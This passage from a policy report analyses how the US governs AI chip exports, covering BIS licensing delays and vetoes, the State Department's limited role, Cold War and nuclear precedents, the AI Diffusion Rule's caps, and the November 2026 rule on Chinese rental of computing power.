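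Waiting times rose too. The average for all BIS applications was 38 days in fiscal 2023. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, gave an average of 62 days across all goods for 2025. That is within the 90-day limit, but many applications may have taken far longer. Warren cited press reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. The chip industry's trade association calculated an average of 76 days for the first half of 2025, but that figure covers only its members' exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, so it is less comparable with the 2023 average.

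She also wrote that BIS had processed 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025, a fifth below the yearly average for 2019 to 2023. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that the number fell in 2025 because companies had filed 15 per cent fewer applications than in 2024 and the government had shut down for 43 days. The drop in filings may explain much of the decline, but the shutdown cannot explain Warren's figure, because it began on 1 October 2025, the day after the fiscal year ended.

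### Vetoes at the top of Commerce

Several people told Bloomberg anonymously that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence and had a computer system for blocking any of them. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, and his predecessors rarely looked at individual cases. The regulations give the under secretary a role in appeals but none in ordinary applications. When companies complained of delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. The same sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word and had delayed chip licences. Bloomberg interviewed more than 20 people for the story.

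Commerce declined to comment. The person familiar with the bureau called the account of Lutnick's role false, and said that the administration had taken more control of BIS's work without causing a backlog. White House spokesman Kush Desai said that BIS was taking a "nimble and hands-on approach" and was no longer "rubberstamping" sensitive decisions. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that Kessler takes national security "quite seriously". She praised him for replacing national limits on chips with strict case-by-case requirements, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None of the three denied that political appointees now have more control over licensing, but they disagree with the critics about whether that is good and whether it slows the work.

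Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attributed much of the dysfunction to the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Warren's letter asked Kessler and Lutnick whether they were personally reviewing applications, and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were still meeting regularly. She asked the same about the End-User Review Committee because BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. If these committees rarely meet, State can make little use of its right to appeal or to propose a listing.

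### What the vote is worth

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the vetoes at Commerce have weakened State's ability to deliver chips more than its ability to oppose a sale. Suppose State's diplomats have promised a friendly government 20,000 chips, and State, Defense and Energy all recommend approval. If Kessler holds the application without deciding, the departments have no decision to appeal. The 90-day limit ought to prevent this, but Clinton's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Secretary of State would have to call Lutnick or the President, which would be possible even if State had no vote. Meanwhile, the foreign government would have reason to doubt that American diplomats can keep their promises.

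State can recommend denying a sale that the White House wants, and can appeal if overruled. But the final appeal goes to the President, whose own staff may have negotiated the deal. At most, State's objection might lead to stricter conditions or put its concerns on record. Its vote probably matters most for ordinary applications, where no senior official has yet promised a particular outcome and State's staff may know something about the buyer that BIS does not.

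The government can also remove State's vote by dropping the licence requirement, because the seller then files no application for State to vote on. According to Warren, BIS changed the UAE's export status in 2026 in a way that gave the Emirati AI company G42 access to advanced chips without individual licences.

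## How the State Department's part developed

American diplomats negotiated over computer exports long before anyone trained an AI model on a GPU. The State Department's current work on chips has precedents in a Cold War committee, the computer export rules of the 1990s and the agreements that govern civil nuclear trade.

### CoCom

From 1950, Western governments met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. When it closed in 1994, CoCom had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. The State Department led the American delegation.

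CoCom operated without a treaty. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods, including computers, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse. Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine misdescribed milling machines to get them past its own government, and the Soviet Union used them to make quieter submarine propellers.

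Soviet buyers could also order through countries outside CoCom. The Export Administration Act of 1979 made the Secretary of State responsible for negotiating with other governments about export restrictions. After a 1985 amendment, American diplomats could offer a country outside CoCom much the same export treatment as CoCom members if it adopted comparable controls. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were among the countries that got easier access this way.

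This closely resembled GPU diplomacy, since other governments changed their conduct in return for easier access to American technology. But the United States asked only that they protect the technology better, a much narrower demand than a peace agreement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, also has a common list, but each member decides on its own sales. Changing the list requires consensus among its members, including Russia. This is probably one reason the United States controls AI chips unilaterally, on the ground of regional stability, and has to persuade its allies one by one.

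### The computer tiers of the 1990s

In January 1996 the Clinton administration introduced rules that sorted countries into four tiers and set a speed limit for each. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers a computer handled:

adjusted speed = operations per second, in millions × (1/3 + bit length/96)

The old formula's adjustment is 1 for 64-bit numbers and two-thirds for 32-bit numbers. TPP, the current measure for AI chips, halves when the bit length halves, so the old formula gave relatively more weight to short numbers.

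| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | At no speed |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Almost always, and approval was unlikely |

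In tier 3 the exporter had to judge whether its customer was civilian, which soon caused trouble. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. State, Commerce, Defense, Energy and the arms control agency then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. State could therefore force a full review on its own, but it could not forbid the sale.

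The speed limits quickly went out of date because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2002 the government had raised the civilian limit for tier 3 from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, an increase of about 27 times. Permission to buy a computer at the old limit was by then worth very little. An offer of today's AI chips can lose its value in the same way if negotiations take years.

The tiers also show that a government can ration computing power without bargaining over it, since Washington alone decided each country's tier. In July 1999 it announced that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic would move to tier 1, four months after they joined NATO. Closer relations may well have helped them, but the rules listed no steps a country could take to earn promotion. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revived tiers, this time for AI chips.

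### Nuclear cooperation agreements

State has much more formal power over civil nuclear exports. To export a reactor or its fuel, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the commission cannot normally grant one unless the buyer's country has a cooperation agreement with the United States. State negotiates these agreements with the Energy Department's technical help and consent.

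Section 123 of the act sets nine conditions for partners that have no nuclear weapons. For example, the partner must accept international inspection of all its nuclear material and get American consent before enriching, reprocessing or passing on American-supplied material. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the supplies back.

The Secretary of State writes an assessment of whether the agreement could help the spread of nuclear weapons. The President must then find in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to American security. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the text. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the President can veto. If the President exempts an agreement from a condition, Congress must vote to approve it, as it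 did for India's agreement in 2008.

American negotiators can ask for more than the law requires. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. In return, the United States promised not to give the UAE's neighbours better terms, and gave the UAE the right to reopen the talks if it did. The agreement shows that a government will accept binding and lasting limits in exchange for strategic technology, at least when the seller's law rules out a sale without them.

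### New technology offices, 2022 to 2025

The State Department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 with roughly 60 staff. The bureau worked on rules for how countries act in cyberspace, telecommunications and digital policy, and freedom online. Congress established the bureau in law that December but gave it no authority over exports. Much of the interest in the bureau concerned hacking. When a House subcommittee reviewed the bureau's future in April 2025, written testimony from FDD, a Washington research institute, titled *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), began with the "daily conflict" against adversaries who use cyber as a weapon.

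The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising chip factories in the United States, also gave the State Department $500 million over five years for secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains abroad. The department could use the money to help a country such as Costa Rica expand chip assembly and testing, but the fund gave it no authority over who could buy Nvidia's products.

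In January 2023 State added a small Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology to coordinate foreign policy on AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and quantum technology. Its work was closer to AI chips than the cyber bureau's was. Like the bureau, it had no legal power over chips, so an envoy could tell a foreign minister what Washington was likely to approve but could not give the approval.

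Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation in April 2025, and in July the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the United States. The special envoy's office appears not to have survived as a separate unit. The cyber bureau moved under the department's senior economic official. State also combined its economic and energy bureaus into the Bureau of Economic, Energy, and Business Affairs. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' notice for a July hearing, lists Caleb Orr as the bureau's head.

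### Jacob Helberg's office

The department's senior economic official is Jacob Helberg, a former adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. He was confirmed in October 2025, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute calls him Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, but the witness list for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026) uses his longer formal title, Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment.

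Helberg launched Pax Silica, State's coalition on AI supply chains, and has become the department's main spokesman on the subject. But his post gives him no power to license chips. The arms control bureau, which answers to a different under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, almost certainly casts State's vote on licences. Helberg could therefore encourage a foreign government to expect chips while DiNanno's staff recommended against the sale, unless Rubio or his deputy settled the matter first.

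Helberg set out the department's aims on 24 February 2026 as the only witness at the House hearing. According to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he told members that he had come "to speak to you about survival", not to discuss tariffs or the technical specifications of chips. He thought the important question about AI was who would control its industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. Pax Silica was meant to reduce this dependence, partly through joint tenders for ports, railways and other infrastructure.

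Helberg also called the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs, "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative". He wanted partner countries to encourage the adoption of AI and said that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" that apply outside the countries that make them. The United States could ask for support on these policies in exchange for chips, but Helberg presented them as a shared outlook rather than a condition.

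Helberg warned that "dependency is vulnerability", yet a country that fills its data centres with American chips depends on Washington for the next generation of them. He answered that the coalition would outcompete coercive systems "without becoming them". Allies had some reason to doubt this. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026) reported that the hearing exposed a tension between courting allies as economic partners and alienating them with tariffs and talk about Greenland and Canada.

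Some members of Congress want State to have more commercial power. In *Rep Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), Representative Young Kim said that State's presence around the world gives it "leverage no other agency possesses". She said the committee would examine whether to return the Foreign Commercial Service to State. The service, whose officers promote American exports from embassies, has belonged to Commerce since 1980. Moving it would give State more people to sell AI systems abroad, but would not change who licenses the chips.

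### The July 2025 executive order

The exports programme that Helberg praised began with *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its "full-stack" packages cover chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security and finished applications. The programme aims to get foreign countries to adopt American systems and rely less on those of American adversaries.

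The order puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the programme. Commerce invites proposals from groups of companies, evaluates them and selects the packages the government will support. It has to consult the Secretary of State and other officials at each main step, but does not need State's agreement.

The Secretary of State gets six tasks, which he is to carry out in consultation with the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of government agencies that he chairs:

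- Develop and carry out a single government strategy for promoting American AI technologies and standards abroad.
- Align technical, financial and diplomatic resources so that the selected packages reach customers faster.
- Coordinate American participation in international initiatives and partnerships with particular countries.
- Help partner countries create regulations, data rules and infrastructure that suit American AI systems.
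- Analyse foreign rules and technical barriers that could hurt American sellers.
- Work with the Small Business Administration to encourage investment in small American firms that make AI technology or equipment.

The Action Group coordinates the government's financing tools. Its members are to support the selected packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies, as far as the law allows. Most of the money belongs to agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, which State cannot order to lend. State has more influence at the International Development Finance Corporation, because the 2018 law that created it made the Secretary of State chair of its board. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also announced a new financing programme at State.

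The order gives State no power over export licences. Every proposal must comply with existing export controls, and a closing clause leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged. The administration's wider AI Action Plan, released with the order, divides the work the same way. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains that the plan calls on Commerce to select the companies and on State and the financing agencies to help with deals afterwards.

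### What the exports programme had produced by late 2026

Commerce opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, set out the terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium had to be led by an American company and offer all five layers of the stack, but it did not need a foreign buyer.

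Under the rules, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company behind an AI model. Commerce can make exceptions for "National Champion Enterprises", foreign firms that supply the main hardware or the models for a package in their home country. These exceptions could help American diplomats with governments that want their own AI systems, though Commerce only has to consult State about them.

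The companies behind a selected package can receive introductions to foreign officials, priority review of their licence applications and referrals for government finance. The call for proposals warns that selection does not guarantee a licence, finance or a customer. Faster review could still be valuable because waits at BIS are long.

The companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In the same report, officials worried that Commerce and State had too few staff for their growing commercial work.

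Commerce had planned to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, 139 days after applications closed. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that commercial diplomats would offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". A second phase was to open on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and do not offer the whole stack. According to the International Trade Administration, Commerce's National SI Center in San Francisco also works with Foreign Commercial Service officers to connect American companies with foreign buyers.

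The main product so far is therefore a list of approved sellers, some of which may export few chips. Salesforce, a business software company, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud service, so its foreign customers would pay to use software and might never own a GPU.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) argues that the government should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Commerce's criteria partly address this concern by favouring proposals where the customer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country such as China, and where American officials could affect the choice. But Commerce can also approve packages for markets where neither condition holds, and a consortium with no buyer in view can hardly show that it needs government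 help to win one.

The programme is designed for export promotion, not GPU diplomacy, but American officials could use it to bargain by making a package, or quicker licences for one, conditional on a change in the other country's policy. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, wrote in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) that the programme could become a significant part of how Washington deals with other countries on AI, alongside Pax Silica.

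### How chip diplomacy differs from the nuclear model

For both AI chips and nuclear exports, another agency issues the licence while the State Department deals with the foreign government. In nuclear trade, the licensing agency normally cannot act until the two governments have an agreement. The Export Control Reform Act has no such requirement for chips, so BIS can license a sale to a country that has made no commitments to the United States, and State cannot hold up the sale by refusing to conclude an agreement.

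State's role as negotiator is not secure either. In November 2026 Commerce announced its own deal with Qatar's government, which would allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). State's role in the chip rules is also uncertain. The November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend its new licence requirement to more countries "in consultation with the Secretary of State or" the President's national security adviser, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, so Commerce can consult the adviser and leave State out.

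Chip diplomacy also lacks fixed conditions. A nuclear partner can find the minimum conditions in the statute, and American negotiators cannot quietly drop one because a President wants a quick deal. With chips, the administration can ask one country for strict security measures and another for help with a peace settlement. This gives it more freedom to bargain, but governments that have accepted strict terms have no assurance that their neighbours will face the same ones. The Emirati nuclear agreement addressed this concern.

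American officials and the exporting companies have to find out for themselves where the chips are and who uses them, because no international body inspects AI chips the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material under its agreements with governments. Licence conditions can restrict resale, but the United States has no general treaty right to demand the chips back if the buyer's government breaks a political promise.

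Congress also has far less control over chip agreements than over nuclear ones. It receives the text of a nuclear agreement, with the Secretary of State's assessment, before it takes effect. Many chip agreements are non-binding memoranda. Since 2023 State has had to send Congress the most significant non-binding agreements, but it can do so after signing them, and Congress has no set period to stop them. If the nuclear procedure had applied to Qatar's chips, State would have led the negotiations, the President would have had to make a written finding on security, and Congress would have had 90 days in session to review the agreement before any chips could leave the country.

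## General rules for dividing chips among countries

Congress has set no minimum terms for chip exports, but the Commerce Department can set general ones by regulation so that officials do not have to negotiate every country's access from scratch. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set numerical limits for most countries, but the department never enforced it. Commerce drafted a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for sales to five more countries and restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but it sets no national limits.

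### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office, partly because bargaining with one country at a time had been slow. After the United States extended its licence requirements to the Gulf in 2023, officials spent months on a single deal to give the Emirati company G42 access to Nvidia chips. They thought this process was too cumbersome to repeat everywhere and wanted to replace much of it with a standard approval system, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

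The first tier contained 18 close partners, which could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. CSIS lists them as Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 11 more European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, which put India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states in the same category as Yemen. CSIS suspects that Washington also judged its allies, without saying so, on whether their export controls and enforcement matched its own.

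Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, which was equal to 49,901 H100s:

49,901 × 15,831 ≈ 790,000,000 TPP

CSIS estimated that this many H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

Many chips did not count towards a country's cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each company, were exempt. A company from a middle-tier country could also apply for trusted status, which came with a separate limit that rose each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 at the end of 2027. One approved company could therefore have had more than six times its country's cap. In return, it had to meet security standards, promise not to use the chips in ways that violated human rights, and show that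 it was cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers.

BIS offered large cloud companies from the first tier a general authorisation to build in most of the world, provided they kept no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

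A percentage limit is hardest on a company that concentrates its investment in one country. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to put the company over the 7 per cent limit. A larger rival could have built the same data centres and stayed under the limit.

### What a government could negotiate in 2025

A middle-tier government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by signing an arrangement with Washington. The Biden White House said such governments would align their export controls, clean energy policies and technology security with those of the United States. The rule set the higher cap but left the details of each government's commitments to the talks. BIS also "strongly encouraged" companies applying for trusted status to get an assurance from their own government first, which would have given the State Department's diplomats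 another subject to negotiate.

Only a few countries would have wanted the doubled cap. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) thought that 50,000 H100-equivalents would meet much of the commercial demand in most middle-tier countries. India was likely to reach that limit quickly, so they proposed a higher allocation for it, with further increases as part of a negotiated agreement.

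The rule did not mention promotion to the first tier, which many governments would probably have valued more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended telling governments that promotion was possible without specifying the required reforms, so that American negotiators could keep their leverage. But a government that does not know what is required may hold back concessions it would otherwise have made, or make some and find that American negotiators want more.

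### How better chips shrink a cap

A cap fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equal to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200 and 60,000 for a GB300. The table converts the main limits in the AI Diffusion Rule using these TPP values.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
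| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| National cap with an arrangement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,400 |
| Trusted middle-tier company, end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 84,400 |

CSIS also estimated that the national cap would allow only about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027, assuming chip performance doubles every 1.9 years.

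A country with 13,200 GB300s would have as much TPP as one with 49,900 H100s, so the smaller number of chips does not itself mean less computing power. But countries with no cap would keep adding faster chips, and the middle tier would fall further behind them. Those 13,200 GB300s would fill less than 3 per cent of a one-gigawatt data centre, which would hold half a million chips by the ratio in Soliman's memo on the Gulf.

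According to CSIS, the rule's stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. Even so, BIS raised the limits for trusted companies every year and could have raised the national caps in the same way. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed automatic increases in the limit for small orders. They would first have cut it from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and order 1,700 for each. The limit would then have doubled every year for three years, reaching about 2,400 H100-equivalents, which is higher than the original limit.

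### Objections and the defenders' reply

Partner governments complained about their rank as well as the number of chips. CSIS listed 19 of NATO's 32 members in the middle tier. India and Israel protested their exclusion from the first tier, and CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent theirs bitterly after their strong support for American security policy. CSIS also feared that some middle-tier countries would respond by developing a modest set of their own AI technologies or by turning to openly published models, to which China was becoming the leading contributor. The rule controlled exports of the most powerful closed models but not of models that anyone could download.

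Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". They argued that buyers facing caps and paperwork would turn to Chinese companies such as Huawei, and that the United States would lose most of the world market. The Carnegie Endowment thought some of this opposition was self-serving, because the rule restricted the companies' sales, but it took the argument about Chinese competition seriously.

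The rule's defenders replied that China had few chips to sell. In January 2025 Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still importing, stockpiling and smuggling Western ones for its own use. American officials argued that as long as this lasted, Washington could demand security measures without losing many customers. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal.

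The rule's defenders also said that the caps would affect few countries, because more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the first tier. But the caps could still have seriously affected those few. CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest, and reported that its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from about 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. The rule would have loosened restrictions on companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had needed a licence for any purchase since 2023, by letting them buy small quantities without one.

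The defenders' strongest argument relied on China's shortage of chips, which was always temporary. The Carnegie Endowment expected American leverage to decline as China learned to make advanced chips at scale. BIS never applied the caps, so nobody knows how many buyers would have gone to Huawei because of them.

### The end of the tiers and a withdrawn replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and partner governments had been protesting against the rule. BIS promised a replacement but did not describe it, and the old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies could not always tell which parts still applied.

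In May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country still needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, as they had since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

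Just before the tiers ended, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned against replacing them entirely with deals with single countries, because State and Commerce did not have enough staff to negotiate dozens of agreements and decide thousands of licences. Washington might then exchange access to chips for trade concessions that turned out to be worth little, or block exports by accident because nobody had time to approve them. They preferred a simpler set of tiers, with more countries in the first, and negotiated deals for a few important states such as those in the Gulf. The long waits for licences in 2025 and 2026 suggest that they were right to worry about staffing.

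In February 2026 Commerce sent the White House a draft that used the size of the purchase as its main test. Press reports in early March described the thresholds. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had a fairly simple review, while larger ones would have needed advance clearance and faced more conditions. If a company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, that country's government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

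The investment condition would have made GPU diplomacy part of a general regulation. It would have applied to very few buyers, because 200,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 12 billion, about 15 times the old national cap. The Saudi and Emirati approvals of November 2025 were far smaller, at up to 35,000 chips per company. The condition would also have favoured rich states. A Gulf government with a sovereign wealth fund could easily have paid, but a poorer country with a useful port or a strong customs service would have had no obvious way to offer those instead of money.

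Commerce withdrew the draft in March. Over the summer the government worked on a narrower measure against Chinese use of remote servers. The Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as a "cut-down" diffusion rule.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which surprised specialists. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

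Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five present an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to China, much of the Middle East and Central Asia before the AI Diffusion Rule, although the UAE has since received easier terms.

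Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted much of this in May 2025. They thought the administration was about to add controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and warned that smugglers would then move to other countries, perhaps India or others in Asia or Latin America. By the time BIS acted, its list also included Brazil. If they are right about smugglers, the list will have to grow. The Commerce Secretary can already add countries to it.

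The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, as long as the seller reports the exports. If Microsoft orders 10,000 GB300s for a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, the seller needs no licence. The seller would need one if YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with a $4.3 billion Nvidia partnership, ordered the same chips for a building next door.

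Under this exclusion, Malaysia can still attract many chips, as long as American companies own them. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants investment and construction jobs. But a government that wants domestic companies or its own agencies to control the hardware now needs permission from the US government, so the United States has more leverage over plans for national AI systems than over data centres in general. The requirement also gives the State Department a vote on these sales, which it didn't have before.

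The rule also makes it harder for a buyer to avoid the controls by designing its own chips and ordering them from a factory such as TSMC's. If the designer lacks US approval, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is evidence that it isn't. Designers from certain countries now have fewer ways to provide that evidence.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

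For many years BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export, a position it stated in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore legally rent them in a foreign data centre. The new rule limits such rentals by controlling the hardware they depend on.

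An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold is equal to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758

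It takes only 333 B200s or 200 GB300s to reach the threshold, and fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 200 of them fill less than three racks. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, any middle-tier company could have bought more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

BIS wants to prevent the training and running of advanced AI models, and the threshold is low for training. CSIS associates models such as GPT-4 with about 10²⁵ operations of training. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a plausible rate for a large training run, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take a little over a year to reach that total. Leading developers use far larger clusters. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and 758 H100s could serve many users.

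A company cannot stay below the threshold simply by renting in several places. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, BIS counts the total of about 12.7 million, and the rental needs a licence.

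The control also applies after the chips are delivered. A data-centre owner who originally served only Malaysian banks needs a licence before switching the same machines to a large Chinese customer, even if the owner had no part in the original export. The control still applies if the American chips are built into a foreign-made system, even when they make up only a small share of it, which other export rules often ignore.

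BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. The exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough for roughly 300,000 chips at the ratio in Soliman's memo. The same kinds of chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so a landlord who relies on the exception will need to know a lot about what the tenant is doing.

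### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS says operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty affects their later chip purchases, so it matters less to operators that don't plan to replace their hardware.

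BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications for all kinds of goods in 2025, according to Senator Warren's letter. At that speed, an operator would have to file within about four weeks of the rule taking effect to have an answer by the deadline. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate grace period, until 21 December 2026, if they meet certain conditions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The objection has some merit, since BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing power was outside its rules. The firm encourages affected companies to raise their concerns with BIS, which is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. BIS could still change the rule, including the threshold and how it adds up linked data centres.

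Businesses reacted before the deadline. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Some of the delayed contracts may go ahead once BIS issues licences, so this figure does not yet measure lost sales. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026).

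### Reactions in Washington and China

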